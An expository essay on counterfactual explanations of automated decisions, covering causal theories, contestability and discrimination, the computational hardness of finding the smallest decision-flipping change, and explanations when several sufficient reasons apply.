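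In a model with hundreds of inputs, this procedure may leave the analyst with dozens of changes to an applicant's figures, and the altered figures may describe a person who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The procedure also does not guarantee the smallest set of changes, which can take much more computation to find. The proof still shows that no matter how complicated a model is, it can have difference makers that someone can find by rerunning it.

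### Causal or mathematical?

Grimsley hoped that non-causal explanations might do better than causal ones, although he rejected one kind outright. Harrison and colleagues (2017) used one AI system to play the video game Frogger and a second to explain its moves. They trained the second on human players' spoken explanations, so it produced what a person might say in that situation, whether or not this matched what the first system had computed. Grimsley calls such statements fictional and considers mathematical explanation more promising.

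In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a trained model is an abstract mathematical object, which many different computers can run. Unlike the electrical charges in a particular chip, a mathematical function has no causes or effects, so strictly speaking an applicant's income does not cause the model's output. The output still depends on the income, in the sense that a different income could have given a different output. Changes to a model's inputs also satisfy all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, if the word "cause" is taken out of them.

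This leaves the problem of why people explain a model's output by its inputs and not the other way round. Causation would account for that direction, but equations can be read in either direction, and the search for the nearest counterfactual starts from the desired output and works back to an input. Buijsman replies that software has a built-in order, because any computer running the model must have the inputs before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output afterwards does not change the inputs.

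Although some writers avoid causal language, *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* recommends understanding the output of explanation methods as causal explanations rather than as the system's reasons, because a reason requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs.

This dispute matters little to the applicant, because both sides would rerun the model with a higher income and get the same answer. If Buijsman is right, causal explanations of neural networks fail, as Grimsley says, but not because the networks are complex, and there are still difference makers.

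### Explaining without the details

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. This definition does not depend on how the system encodes its information. A hiring system's code may never mention reference letters, yet weak letters explain a rejection if better ones would have improved the applicant's chances, with the rest of the application unchanged. Vaassen concludes that learning how outputs vary with inputs is easier than grasping the underlying mathematics. It is also more useful to a rejected applicant, who gains nothing from hearing that their application activated node 64879508.

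He imagines a recruitment system, GOV-1, that selects government employees better than any team of humans could. Nobody knows how it weighs the answers to its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to aim for higher grades or a place on an international exchange programme. GOV-1 may be fair and reliable, but it makes the student's life harder to plan. The example poses a difficulty for Taylor's proposal to judge automated systems by their outcomes, since GOV-1's outcomes are excellent.

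Vaassen later defended his position in two blog posts. In *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (Cardiff University, 2024), he calls the claim that complex AI decisions cannot be meaningfully explained "undersupported". He adds that if the claim were true, nobody should use such systems for high-stakes decisions.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that omitting details from an explanation does harm only if the details affect which change would have led to a different outcome. A bad driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal, even though this leaves out nearly everything about how the car works. Scientists likewise use the ideal gas law to explain how gases behave, although it omits the size of molecules and the attraction between them.

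The analogy is incomplete because physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, but nobody has a comparable guide to when a simplified picture of a neural network will be misleading. Vaassen admits that explanation tools sometimes omit crucial details, and he calls it an "outstanding empirical question" whether they can reliably give the right explanations where organisations use them. His view on this is close to Taylor's.

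But the gap matters only for tools that use a simpler stand-in to predict what the model would do. If the bank reruns the model itself with an income of 50, it gets the exact answer for that one change.

### One case or a general rule?

Knowing exactly how one change would have altered a decision may still explain very little. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) give the example of Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000 who is refused a bank loan. He learns that he would have got it with an income of $35,000. He still does not know whether a smaller rise would have improved his score at all, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They point out that physicists would not accept a few such statements in place of the governing equation. Following Woodward, they argue that a satisfactory explanation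 needs both an equation that is at least approximately true and counterfactuals that the equation supports.

The explanation method CLEAR estimates how changing a fact about a person would change a model's prediction, and it measures the error in that estimate. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning over $50,000 a year. CLEAR generated altered versions of this person's data, ran them through the network and fitted an equation to the results. According to the equation, the probability would have been 0.61 if the person had been married, while the network itself gave 0.57. CLEAR reports this error of 0.04 so users can see how far to trust the equation.

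Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI), makes a similar argument using the example of a broken window. He thinks "If the baseball had been slower, the window would not have broken" sounds like an explanation only because listeners fill in the rule that a ball above a certain speed breaks glass. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been massive enough, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but that counterfactual explains hardly anything unless someone mentions gravity.

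Listeners can also infer the wrong rule from an explanation. In the harder loan model, the applicant who owed 8 needed an income of 46 to be approved. She may well pass this on to the applicant who owed 10, who would be rejected at any income.

Experiments with users give some support to this worry. Buijsman reports a study by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in which some participants saw two counterfactual cases for each of a system's decisions. These participants were no better than people given no explanation at identifying the relevant factor or predicting what the system would do. Other participants saw a rule instead, such as that an alcohol intake of 1 unit or less would have led to a normal dose of insulin. They were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting what the system would do. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people generalise from explanations of single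 cases, usually incorrectly.

These are good reasons to also give people a rule when a short and accurate one exists. (The insulin rule is itself a counterfactual that covers a range of values instead of one.) But White and d'Avila Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complex for non-technical users, and that a bank customer may only want to know which inputs mattered most. Neither argument shows that counterfactuals fail to identify difference makers, since Mr Jones would have got the loan on $35,000.

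### Some of the causes or all of them?

Huang and Grote (*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, 2026) credit Baron (2023) with showing that counterfactual explanations can capture difference makers under certain conditions. Baron set two tests based on Woodward's definition of a cause. A method of explanation passes the basic test if it always gives people some genuine causal information, and the complete test if it always gives them all of the causal information.

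By this definition, a counterfactual that changes a single input clearly identifies a cause, but it is harder to tell whether one that changes several inputs does. In the harder loan model, the original applicant would have got the loan with an income of 60 and a debt of 8, but no income would have been enough if the debt had stayed the same. Baron solves this by treating income and debt as a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers. Woodward's definition permits this because it leaves the choice of variables open. The pair is then a cause, and income is part of a cause. An analyst can group any number of inputs this way, so counterfactual explanations always pass the basic test.

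This seems slightly too broad. Suppose the application form also asks for a house number, which has no effect on the score. Savings of 20 and a different house number would have got the applicant the loan, so grouping the two would make the house number part of a cause. Requiring every change in the group to be necessary would exclude it, and the analyst can check this requirement by undoing the changes one at a time.

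Counterfactual explanations fail the complete test. Baron shows this with a model that has only three possible sets of input values. In the original loan example, these could be the applicant's actual data, the same data with an income of 50, and the same data with savings of 20. Both changes lead to approval, but the income change is closer to the actual data (a distance of 0.5, against 1 for the savings change).

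A search for the nearest change returns only the income of 50. But savings are a cause too, since changing them alone also flips the decision. Searching for the two or three nearest changes would help here, but it would not guarantee finding every cause, because some other input might flip the decision only at a more extreme value.

The omission matters most to somebody who wants to contest the refusal. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that the bank's model counted his race against him. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that always places changes of race further away than changes of income, savings or debt. Its explanations would all be true, but none would mention race as long as some other change was enough to reverse the refusal. An honest bank could leave out race by accident, because designers often stop the search from altering characteristics that people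 cannot change, to keep the advice practical.

Baron would therefore give people two lists. One would be a searchable database of every cause and part of a cause, and the other would contain practical suggestions. He leaves open whether anyone could compute the complete list in practice.

### Which errors can a counterfactual expose?

Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Someone contesting a decision assumes that it was wrong, and the organisation may not want them to find out why, whereas someone looking for advice can usually assume that the organisation made a sound decision and is willing to help.

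In discrimination cases, the right counterfactual can be powerful evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after an algorithm took his personality test results into account. His complaint depended on whether he would have got an interview with better test results. He also needed to show that his disorder explained the results and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs helped him show that it was irrelevant. Another applicant with the same counterfactual but a poor work record might not have had a case.

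The nearest counterfactual is often the wrong one for this purpose. In Huang and Grote's example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, which is the smallest change, but he would also have got it if he had been white. The employer has no incentive to mention the second fact, but Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on it, no matter how far the distance measure puts it from his actual case.

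Checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination that depends on a combination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking each characteristic and every combination. Two characteristics with one alternative value each require three checks, and ten require 1,023. Huang and Grote also mention that a model can discriminate through a proxy, such as a ZIP code in a segregated city. If race is not an input, nobody can rerun the model with a different race.

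Some errors do not involve forbidden inputs. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he were not vegan. This pattern is generally reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough about iron, anaemia and thalassemia to see this.

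Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. She will notice the error if the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, because her actual ratio is already below it, but not if the bank tells her about her savings instead. Showing Aisha the record and asking whether it is correct would be simpler, and banks in Colorado will have to do this in some form from 2027.

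Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. Behm could have asked about his personality test and then about his race, instead of being told that he would have got the job with a PhD. People could then use what they know about their own circumstances, and an organisation would find it harder to pick only the explanations that suit it. But unlimited queries could reveal the model, and perhaps sensitive information, so Huang and Grote accept that there has to be a limit. People may also not know what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of their habits is relevant. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge to help people choose their queries and interpret the answers.

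This would take a lot of resources, and Huang and Grote do not settle how much is acceptable. It would probably help most when a person already suspects something specific, as Behm might have suspected the personality test. It would do much less to clear an organisation of discrimination. With ten queries, a person could test ten suspect characteristics separately, but 1,013 combinations of two or more would remain untested.

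## Can the smallest change that flips a decision be computed?

A refused applicant who doesn't suspect a particular reason may want to know the smallest change that would have got them the loan. One way to search is to start from an approved customer's data and change the values back to the applicant's one at a time, keeping each reversal only if the loan is still approved. This always finds a set of changes that works, but the set can be much larger than necessary.

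Suppose a bank makes ten checks on each applicant, of their identity, address, employment and so on. An applicant can pass each check with a separate document, or pass all ten by having a guarantor. The bank lends to anyone who passes every check and refuses everyone else, including an applicant who has neither documents nor a guarantor. An approved customer has all ten documents and a guarantor. If the analyst starts from this customer's data and removes the guarantor first, the decision is still an approval, so she leaves the guarantor out. Removing any of the documents then leads to a refusal. She ends up with ten changes, each necessary given the others, although adding a guarantor alone would have reversed the applicant's refusal.

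A trained model does not come with a description that makes the smallest change obvious, so computer scientists ask whether a general method could find it for every model of a given type. They usually turn this into the yes-or-no question of whether a change of size at most k flips the decision. Size can be the number of altered inputs or some other distance measure. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem "minimum change required".

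Anyone who knows the smallest change can answer the yes-or-no question for every k, so if that question is hard, finding the smallest change is hard too. Anyone who can answer the question quickly can also find the size of the smallest change, by trying k = 1, k = 2 and so on until the answer is yes.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists generally count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, grows much faster, doubling each time n increases by one. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

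The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time method can answer. The class NP contains those for which someone can quickly check a "yes", given the right evidence. The smallest-change question for a neural network is in NP because the evidence is an altered set of inputs, which can be checked by running the model once and counting the changes. Finding those inputs may take much longer, as a Sudoku can take an hour to solve and seconds to check. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same class. The question has been open for 55 years, according to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

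A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one in polynomial time.

Barceló and colleagues start from the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether one can pick k points in a diagram of points and lines so that every line ends at at least one of them. The bank's checks are a simple case. The points are the guarantor and the ten documents, and each check is a line between the two items that satisfy it. Picking the guarantor covers all ten lines.

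Now suppose a check can accept either item from any pair, so the diagram can have any shape. A small neural network can carry out this policy with one unit per check, which computes max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are each 1 if the applicant has supplied the corresponding item and 0 if not. The unit gives 1 if both items are missing and 0 otherwise, and the bank lends if the units add up to 0. For an applicant who has supplied nothing, the smallest flip is the smallest set of items that covers every check. A fast method for finding smallest flips in neural networks would therefore give a fast method for solving vertex cover and every other problem in NP.

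### A logic puzzle inside a small network

At the bank with the paired checks, it is at least easy to find some flip, because an applicant can supply every item. In other networks, even that is hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) constructs such a network from a logic problem known as 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "not A, or B, or not C". Each clause joins three statements about the variables with "or", so it fails only if all three are false. The example fails only if A is true, B is false and C is true. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the clauses. With three variables one can try all eight choices, but with 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰, which is too many to try.

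The network has two inputs for each variable, one that stands for "A is true" and one for "A is false". All of them start at 0. Its single hidden layer contains two kinds of units:

- For each clause, a unit outputs 0 if at least one of the clause's three inputs is 1, and a very large number M if none is. For the clause above, it can compute M × max(0, 1 − "A is false" − "B is true" − "C is false").
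- For each variable, a unit outputs M if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. This penalises the contradiction of making A both true and false.

The network adds up these outputs, and a bank could lend only if the total is 0. The total is 0 only if the inputs satisfy every clause without contradiction, so anyone who finds such inputs has solved the logic problem. If both inputs for a variable are 0, the variable can take either value. A problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 200 inputs and 500 hidden units.

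No bank would train such a network, but the proof only requires that it could exist, because a method that is fast on every network must also be fast on this one. The result therefore concerns the worst case and implies very little about how long the search takes in a typical credit model.

### Easy models and hard ones

Artelt and colleagues also surveyed others' proofs for different types of models. Finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for a single linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and for a single decision tree. It is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are neural networks whose units replace negative values with zero, and NP-hard for additive tree models, which combine the outputs of many trees.

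For a linear classifier, the smallest flip can be found by making the most helpful changes first. Suppose a bank gives 5 points for owning a home, 4 for a permanent job and 2 for a guarantor, takes away 3 for a missed payment, and lends at 8 points. An applicant with a missed payment and none of the advantages has −3 points and needs 11 more. The two most helpful changes, a home and a permanent job, add only 9 points, so no two changes are enough. A clean payment record brings the gain to 12, so the smallest flip has three changes. Sorting the inputs by how many points the applicant would gain from changing each one would work almost as easily with thousands of inputs.

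A decision tree applies a series of tests to the applicant's inputs, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that contains the decision. For each leaf that approves the loan, one can count how many inputs would have to change to reach it, and take the lowest count. A tree with 1,000 leaves requires at most 1,000 counts.

Finding the smallest change that flips a decision is easy for a single linear classifier but NP-complete for an ensemble of them. A change that moves one member towards approval may move another towards refusal, so no single ranking of the changes holds for the whole ensemble.

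The survey also lists monotonic models as easy, but that holds only for finding a flip in which every change is needed. The analyst's undoing procedure finds such a flip, but it may leave her with ten documents when one guarantor would have been enough. Finding the smallest flip can still be hard. The bank with the paired checks has a monotonic model, since an extra document never hurts, yet finding its smallest flip amounts to solving vertex cover.

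The difficulty also depends on the kind of inputs and the distance measure. The nearest-neighbour method decides a case by looking at the most similar past cases. Finding the smallest change that flips its decision is NP-complete when the inputs are yes-or-no. With continuous inputs, such as income, the problem is still NP-complete if distance is the sum of the absolute changes, but it can be solved in polynomial time if distance is measured in a straight line.

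The smallest change that flips the decision of a single linear classifier is easy to compute, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the altered data must also describe a plausible person and plausibility is measured by a neural network. Nobody seems to have established the complexity of finding counterfactuals that respect causal relations, such as the effect of a pay rise on savings. Artelt and colleagues call this gap alarming, because people who act on such advice need it to account for causality.

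Network depth also seems to affect how hard the problem is. Minimum change required is already NP-hard for neural networks with only a few layers, so NP-hardness does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale of difficulty and found, for example, that the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result depends on a further unproved assumption and on a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

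They also studied sufficient reasons, which are sets of input values that guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. In their example, an automated system rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its other features. For a neural network, finding the smallest sufficient reason is probably harder than finding the smallest change that flips the decision, because a proposed answer is hard to check. One run of the model can confirm that a change flips the decision, but confirming that 10 of 100 yes-or-no inputs guarantee a refusal may mean checking all 2⁹⁰ combinations of the other 90. Even for a single decision tree, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

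### Settling for an answer that is not the best

Finding a change that is guaranteed to be close to the smallest, say at most twice as large, can also be hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a result by Weng and colleagues (2018) showing that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method for ReLU networks will in some cases return a change roughly ln n times larger than necessary, where n is the number of units. For 1,000 units, ln n is about 7.

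Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a decision-flipping change within a factor of 2ⁿ of the smallest, where n is now the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models, all with discrete inputs. It also holds for exponents of n², n³ or any other polynomial in n.

This factor applies to the whole quantity that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which combines the size of the change with a penalty for missing the target score. In the 3-SAT network, any input that misses the target of 0 misses it by at least M, so its penalty is at least M². Artelt and colleagues make M so large that this penalty exceeds the best possible value multiplied by the permitted factor. A method that kept within the factor would therefore have to hit the target exactly, and so solve the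 logic problem, which means nobody can guarantee finding a flip at all.

But a bank that has already approved someone can flip a rejection by replacing the applicant's data with that person's. If the bank uses 100 yes-or-no inputs and measures a flip by the number of inputs changed, this takes at most 100 changes. The smallest flip takes at least one, so copying takes at most 100 times as many changes as necessary. This is a weak guarantee, but it shows that the exponential result does not carry over to such a bank. The result of Weng and colleagues is closer to the bank's situation because it concerns the size of the change itself.

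Artelt and colleagues still support pursuing counterfactual explanations. They suggest looking for a reasonably good change instead of the best one, and studying average cases instead of the worst. They also point out that almost all the known results assume discrete inputs, leaving continuous ones largely unexplored. Where an application requires the smallest change, they think some types of models may be unsuitable. This seems the right conclusion, because the proofs rule out a guarantee of finding the smallest change quickly in every network, while Taylor's doubt is about whether people can reliably get a useful explanation, which need not give the smallest change.

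### Short changes and complete lists

Explanations that people can use often involve changing only a few inputs, and such changes are much easier to search for. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 30 ways to change one, 435 ways to change two and 4,060 ways to change three, so an analyst can test every change of up to three inputs in 4,525 reruns. If none of them flips the decision, she can truthfully tell the applicant that no change of three inputs or fewer would have flipped it. With 100 inputs, she needs 166,750 reruns, which take less than three minutes at 1,000 reruns per second. With 500 inputs, she needs about 21 million, which take almost six hours at the same speed.

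Inputs that can take many values make the search longer. If each of the 30 inputs has ten alternative values instead of one, the number of reruns rises from 4,525 to about 4.1 million. The analyst can also miss a flip that requires a value between those she tries, such as an income of 46 when she tries only 45 and 50.

A complete list of difference makers, which Baron wanted people to have alongside practical suggestions, takes far more computation. Thirty inputs have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 subsets, and testing them all would take more than 12 days at 1,000 reruns per second. With 40 inputs it would take about 35 years. An analyst can stop at the first flip if she wants a single explanation, or after trying all the smaller changes if she wants the smallest. For a complete list, she has to test every subset unless she knows enough about the model to skip some.

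The list itself can also be too long to use. Suppose a bank makes 15 checks, and each has its own pair of acceptable documents. An applicant with no documents can choose either one from each pair, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 flips. Each flip needs all 15 of its changes. No computer can shorten this list, although the sentence "Bring one document from each pair" describes all of it.

The difficulty of the computation also depends on the type of model. According to Artelt and colleagues, listing all counterfactuals takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-complete for monotonic models.

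### What solvers manage in practice

NP-hard problems are common in logistics and timetabling, and software can solve many of them exactly without trying every possibility. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) applies such software to models made of many decision trees. These are still among the strongest models for data in tables, and loan applications usually take that form.

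A tree compares each number with fixed thresholds, so many values have the same effect. If the only income thresholds anywhere in the model are 30, 45 and 50, the solver has to consider only four ranges of income, because all incomes within a range are treated alike. Every set of inputs leads to exactly one leaf in each tree. The solver searches for the smallest change that moves the inputs into a combination of ranges whose leaves together produce an approval. It discards whole groups of combinations once it can show that their ranges are incompatible or that they require too large a change. This is essential because 14 inputs with 20 ranges each would give about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no smaller change would flip the decision.

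Khouna and colleagues compared four exact methods on ten data sets with 5 to 57 inputs and 210 to 45,222 records. These included a set of credit card data (14 inputs, 29,623 records), a German credit data set (9 inputs, 1,000 records), and data on the COMPAS risk score (5 inputs, 5,278 records). Their own method, which uses constraint programming, performed best overall. A method that translates the search into a logic problem did particularly well on forests in which each tree casts one vote.

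The results are encouraging for lenders that use a limited number of inputs, but they are weaker evidence for lenders that use several hundred, and they do not cover neural networks.

*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) notes that even for trees, solving each case exactly soon becomes too slow when the ensemble is large or people want an immediate answer. It proposes doing most of the computation in advance. Any ensemble of trees is equivalent to a single, usually much larger tree that divides the possible inputs into boxes, each with one decision. Once a computer has built and indexed this map of boxes, it can look up the nearest box with the opposite decision. In experiments on artificial and real data, this method found the smallest change fast enough for interactive use. This does not contradict the hardness proofs, because the map can become enormous in the worst case. But a bank has to build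 the map only once for each model and can then use it for every applicant.

Most people compute counterfactuals with heuristics, search methods that often find a good answer without guaranteeing its quality. For neural networks, they commonly follow the slope of the model's output towards the target, as Wachter and colleagues did. For trees and for inputs without a natural order, such as occupation, they often use evolutionary methods, which alter many candidate answers at random and keep the best. Artelt and colleagues say the resulting explanations are often useful even though they are not optimal.

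Khouna and colleagues cite earlier tests on tree ensembles in which heuristics returned changes more than ten times larger than necessary. If an extra £2,000 of income would have been enough for approval, an error of that size would lead the bank to tell the applicant to earn £20,000 more. The statement would still be true if the larger rise also led to approval, but the applicant could reasonably take it as a reason to give up. The size of the error may also vary between applicants, so that some are given nearly the smallest change and others a much more demanding one. A bank could therefore treat people unequally in its explanations even if its decisions were fair.

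### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, there was also an argument that exact search must take exponential time in the worst case. NP-hardness alone does not imply this, because some running times lie between polynomial and exponential. The argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, for some constant c greater than 0, every method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The network built from a 3-SAT problem has only two inputs per variable, so if the hypothesis had been true, any method that finds flips in all such networks would have needed exponential time in the number of inputs in the worst case.

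OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with methods that solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input, and the proof-checking software Lean has verified a formal version.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that the consequences are limited. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true. The new methods also do not speed up NP problems in general. Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem, for example, are no easier than before, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

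The same obstacle probably applies to counterfactual search. Using the new methods on a neural network would require translating it into a 3-SAT problem, with variables for the intermediate calculations as well as the inputs. A network with 100 inputs could easily require many thousands of variables.

The methods also would not help in practice with problems already in the right form. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that its method tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input.

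The NP-hardness proofs are unaffected because they never relied on the hypothesis. Their practical importance depends on P and NP being different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in this from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture in algebra. Basu and Sabin point out that even if P and NP were the same, a proof of this might not provide a method fast enough to use.

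## What if no single input makes a difference?

Sometimes no single input made the difference to a decision, so even unlimited computing power could not find one. In the United States, a family with net assets above $100,000 cannot get public housing, and neither can a family that owns a home suitable for it to live in. Suppose a family fails both rules. With lower assets, it would still have been refused because of the home, and without the home, it would still have been refused because of the assets. Neither fact passes the but-for test, although together they fully explain the refusal.

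When no single input makes a difference, the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that two or more separate facts are each enough for it. Automated decisions are prone to this because many apply a list of conditions, and one person can fail several.

### Halpern and Pearl's repair

The usual example in the literature on causation is a forest fire. Two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest. It seems wrong to conclude that neither match caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, therefore keep the but-for test but let other facts vary while they apply it. Roughly, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

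- The fact and the outcome both occurred.
- Under some setting of the other variables, possibly contrary to what happened, changing the fact would prevent the outcome.
- With the fact left as it was, the outcome still occurs under that setting. It must also occur if one makes only part of the setting, or returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous, such as a sneeze that accompanied the match.

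To test whether the first match is a cause, suppose the second arsonist had dropped none. The forest would then burn with the first match and survive without it, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause for the same reason. In the housing case, the family's assets caused the refusal because they would have made the difference if the family had owned no home. By the same reasoning, the home also caused it.

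This definition helps an auditor because it still counts a relevant fact as a cause when another fact would have produced the same outcome. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what to change. In the original case, saving the forest would have required stopping both arsonists. If the fire had needed both matches, each match would still count as a cause, but stopping either arsonist would have been enough. A family that learns only that its assets and its home were causes therefore cannot tell whether it has to change one of them or both.

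The third condition can widen the gap between causes and advice. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Only Suzy's throw should count as a cause. The third condition excludes Billy's throw because his rock never hit the bottle, and with that fact held fixed, his throw would not have broken it. Software can produce the same pattern. If the housing authority's program checks assets first and stops at the first failed rule, only the assets caused this refusal. Citing only the assets would be accurate but would advise the applicant poorly, because once the assets pass, the program will check the home and refuse the application again.

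Halpern's modified definition is stricter because it lets one hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) points out that, under this definition, neither of two sufficient sources of fire is a cause by itself, but the two together are. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also calculates each source's degree of responsibility, which is 1/2 here and would be 1 if the fire had needed both.

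This version suits the family better. When the only variables are a model's inputs and its decision, holding the other inputs at their actual values means leaving them unchanged. The causes in the modified sense are therefore exactly the sets of inputs that would have flipped the decision if changed together, where no smaller part of the set would have done so. For the family, that set is its assets and its home.

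### Sufficient reasons and the changes that undo them

One can also explain a refusal by citing what guaranteed it. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* gives an example of a fire with two arsonists, in which either arsonist alone explains the fire, even though stopping him would not have prevented it. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, distinguishes sufficient explanations, which give conditions that guarantee an outcome, from counterfactual ones.

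A guarantee is risky if it depends on something it doesn't state. In an example from Beckers, a bank lends when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and an applicant's savings equal their initial deposit plus 30% of their income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. Someone tells the applicant that this income and deposit are enough. The applicant then spends 20,000 of the savings, and the bank turns the application down. The safest guarantee holds whatever the other inputs are, which is how the previous section defined a sufficient reason. From here on, a sufficient reason also contains nothing unnecessary.

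A contrastive set is a set of inputs that can flip the decision when changed together. A set of inputs is contrastive if and only if it includes at least one input from every sufficient reason.

To prove this, note that if a change alters none of the inputs in some sufficient reason, that reason still guarantees the refusal. Conversely, suppose that no change to a given set of inputs flips the decision. Then the values of all the other inputs together guarantee the refusal, so they contain a sufficient reason that includes no input from the given set.

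The bank with the points system illustrates this (5 for a home, 4 for a permanent job, 2 for a guarantor, −3 for a missed payment, and a loan at 8). The best possible score is 11, so anything that costs an applicant more than 3 points guarantees a refusal. An applicant with a missed payment and none of the advantages has three sufficient reasons:

- no home, which caps the score at 6
- no permanent job, which caps it at 7
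- no guarantor together with a missed payment, which also cap it at 6

Any successful change has to affect all three, so the applicant needs a home, a permanent job, and either a guarantor or a clean payment record.

The same result explains why one guarantor could replace ten documents at the bank in the previous section. Each failed check corresponded to a sufficient reason for the decision, which combined a missing document with the missing guarantor. All ten reasons included the missing guarantor, so adding a guarantor removed them all. If each check had accepted only its own document, the ten reasons would have been separate, and changing the decision would have required all ten documents.

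### True reasons that lead to a second refusal

The public-housing case comes from Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, who credits the result about sufficient reasons to earlier work on diagnosis and formal explanation and uses it to predict when explanations will fail. Gemma-4-12B, a language model, received the housing rules and the family's application. It explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. This is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will fail because of the home. (Selling the home may not be enough either, since the proceeds could push the assets back over the limit.)

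Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to software or decide what may run on a computer cluster, and three determine eligibility for food assistance, federal student aid and public housing in the United States. Each program was small enough for a computer to try every possible combination of facts.

Two or more sufficient reasons applied in 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations that lead to a denial under the food-assistance rules (70%), 3,246 of 3,428 for student aid (95%), and 2,204 of 2,292 for public housing (96%). These shares count each possible combination once, so they don't directly describe real applicants, and people who know that they fail several rules may well not apply. In six of the seven systems, in at least 95% of denials with several sufficient reasons, no single reason, even a correct one, showed how to reverse the denial. In the seventh,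 any one reason did, because all the reasons shared a fact about the requester's role.

Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 denials, half of which were selected because they had several reasons. Written rules had decided each case, and the models usually saw those rules, so they were not explaining their own decisions. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited. A program then checked whether any change to those facts that left the person's request the same would have reversed the denial.

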